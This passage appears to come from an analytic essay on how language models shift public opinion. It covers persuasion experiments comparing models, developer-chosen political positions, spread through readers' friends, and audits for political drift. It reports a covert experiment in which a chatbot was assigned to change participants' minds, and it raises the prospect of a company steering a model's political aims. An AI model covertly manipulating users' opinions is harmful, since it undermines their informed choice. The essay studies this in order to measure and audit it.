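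Experiments can measure these differences by changing one thing at a time. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues gave two models the same task, arguing about basic income. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, Claude Sonnet 5 moved opinion by 0.82 standard deviations and DeepSeek V3.2 by 0.56. Changing the model therefore changed the effect by 0.26 standard deviations, while replacing the persuasive conversation with an unrelated one removed the whole effect. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found differences between models in experiments with 19,145 people. Of the seven models tested, those in the Claude family were the most persuasive and Grok was the least.

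One user's request usually shapes one conversation, whereas a developer's change to the model can shape all of them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides in a political contest had equal access to the best models, the companies that built them could tilt the outcome by deciding which positions the models will argue for. Like the shared recommendation, that single choice would reach everyone, carrying few bits but changing many opinions. When users decide what the model should argue, most of the bits come from them, as they did when a user pasted random tokens for an agent to save.

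None of this determines who is morally or legally responsible for an effect. For example, a developer can be the only one able to prevent an effect that it never wanted, and a user can want an effect that someone else's model would have produced anyway.

### Readers who pass a message on

Suppose each of the million readers has 20 friends who didn't see the recommendation, and that no two readers share a friend. Each friend is 10 points more likely to support the policy if the reader does. The recommendation moves the reader by 1 point, so it moves each friend by a tenth of a point. Each friend's opinion carries about 0.0000007 bits about the recommendation, a hundredth as much as the reader's. But there are 20 million friends, so about 20,000 of their opinions depend on it, twice as many as among the readers.

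Readers who pass a message on to friends can greatly increase the number of people affected, but they can't add information about the model's original choice, so the total for readers and friends is still at most 1 bit. Yakura and colleagues make a similar point with a simulated social network, in which a word favoured by one highly connected source spread to people who had no direct contact with that source.

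If the readers could have kept quiet, their friends' 20,000 opinions depend on both the model's recommendation and the readers' decision to talk. It is reasonable to attribute all 20,000 to the model when asking what would change if its advice were different, but also attributing them to the readers and adding the two totals would count them twice. A reader who rewrites the message, checks its claims or argues against it also changes what the friends receive, so the model's effect several people away may bear little relation to its original text.

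Experiments are also more complicated when people pass messages on. Hardt and colleagues' method for estimating performative power from individual users assumes that what one person sees doesn't affect another. If half of a group of friends use a changed version of a model and the others use the old one, the second half may hear the new arguments from the first. This makes the two halves more alike, so the comparison understates the effect. Researchers could instead assign each town or school to a single version, which keeps most friends together but requires many more participants.

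### Breadth without coordination

A model can influence millions of people without having a goal of doing so. The spread of the word "delve" seems to be an example. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports that the pattern is consistent with an origin in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for answers people rate highly. If so, the model acquired a small preference in training that then appeared in a vast number of separate conversations.

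Conversations that run on the same model can share a bias without exchanging information. The model is their common cause, much as a shared pattern made neighbouring elements in Schreiber's simulated chain match even though nothing passed between them. Coordination would require some conversations to affect others, for example through shared files or messages. Researchers could test for coordination by changing one conversation and checking whether the model behaves differently in the others. If it doesn't, the similarity comes from the model they share.

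Coordination also doesn't show that an agent has a goal on the scale of the total effect. For example, the 2010 market fall didn't show that a selling program had the goal of moving the whole market. The chatbot in the covert experiment had an assigned goal, but it was to change one person's mind at a time. It argued for basic income with some participants and against it with others, so its conversations didn't share a common goal.

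If a company gave its model a single political aim, the number of users would not reveal it. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors regularly send a chatbot the same prompts and check whether its answers become more political. These audits could detect a change in the model's answers well before anyone could measure a change in public opinion, but the auditors would still have to find out whether someone had intended it.
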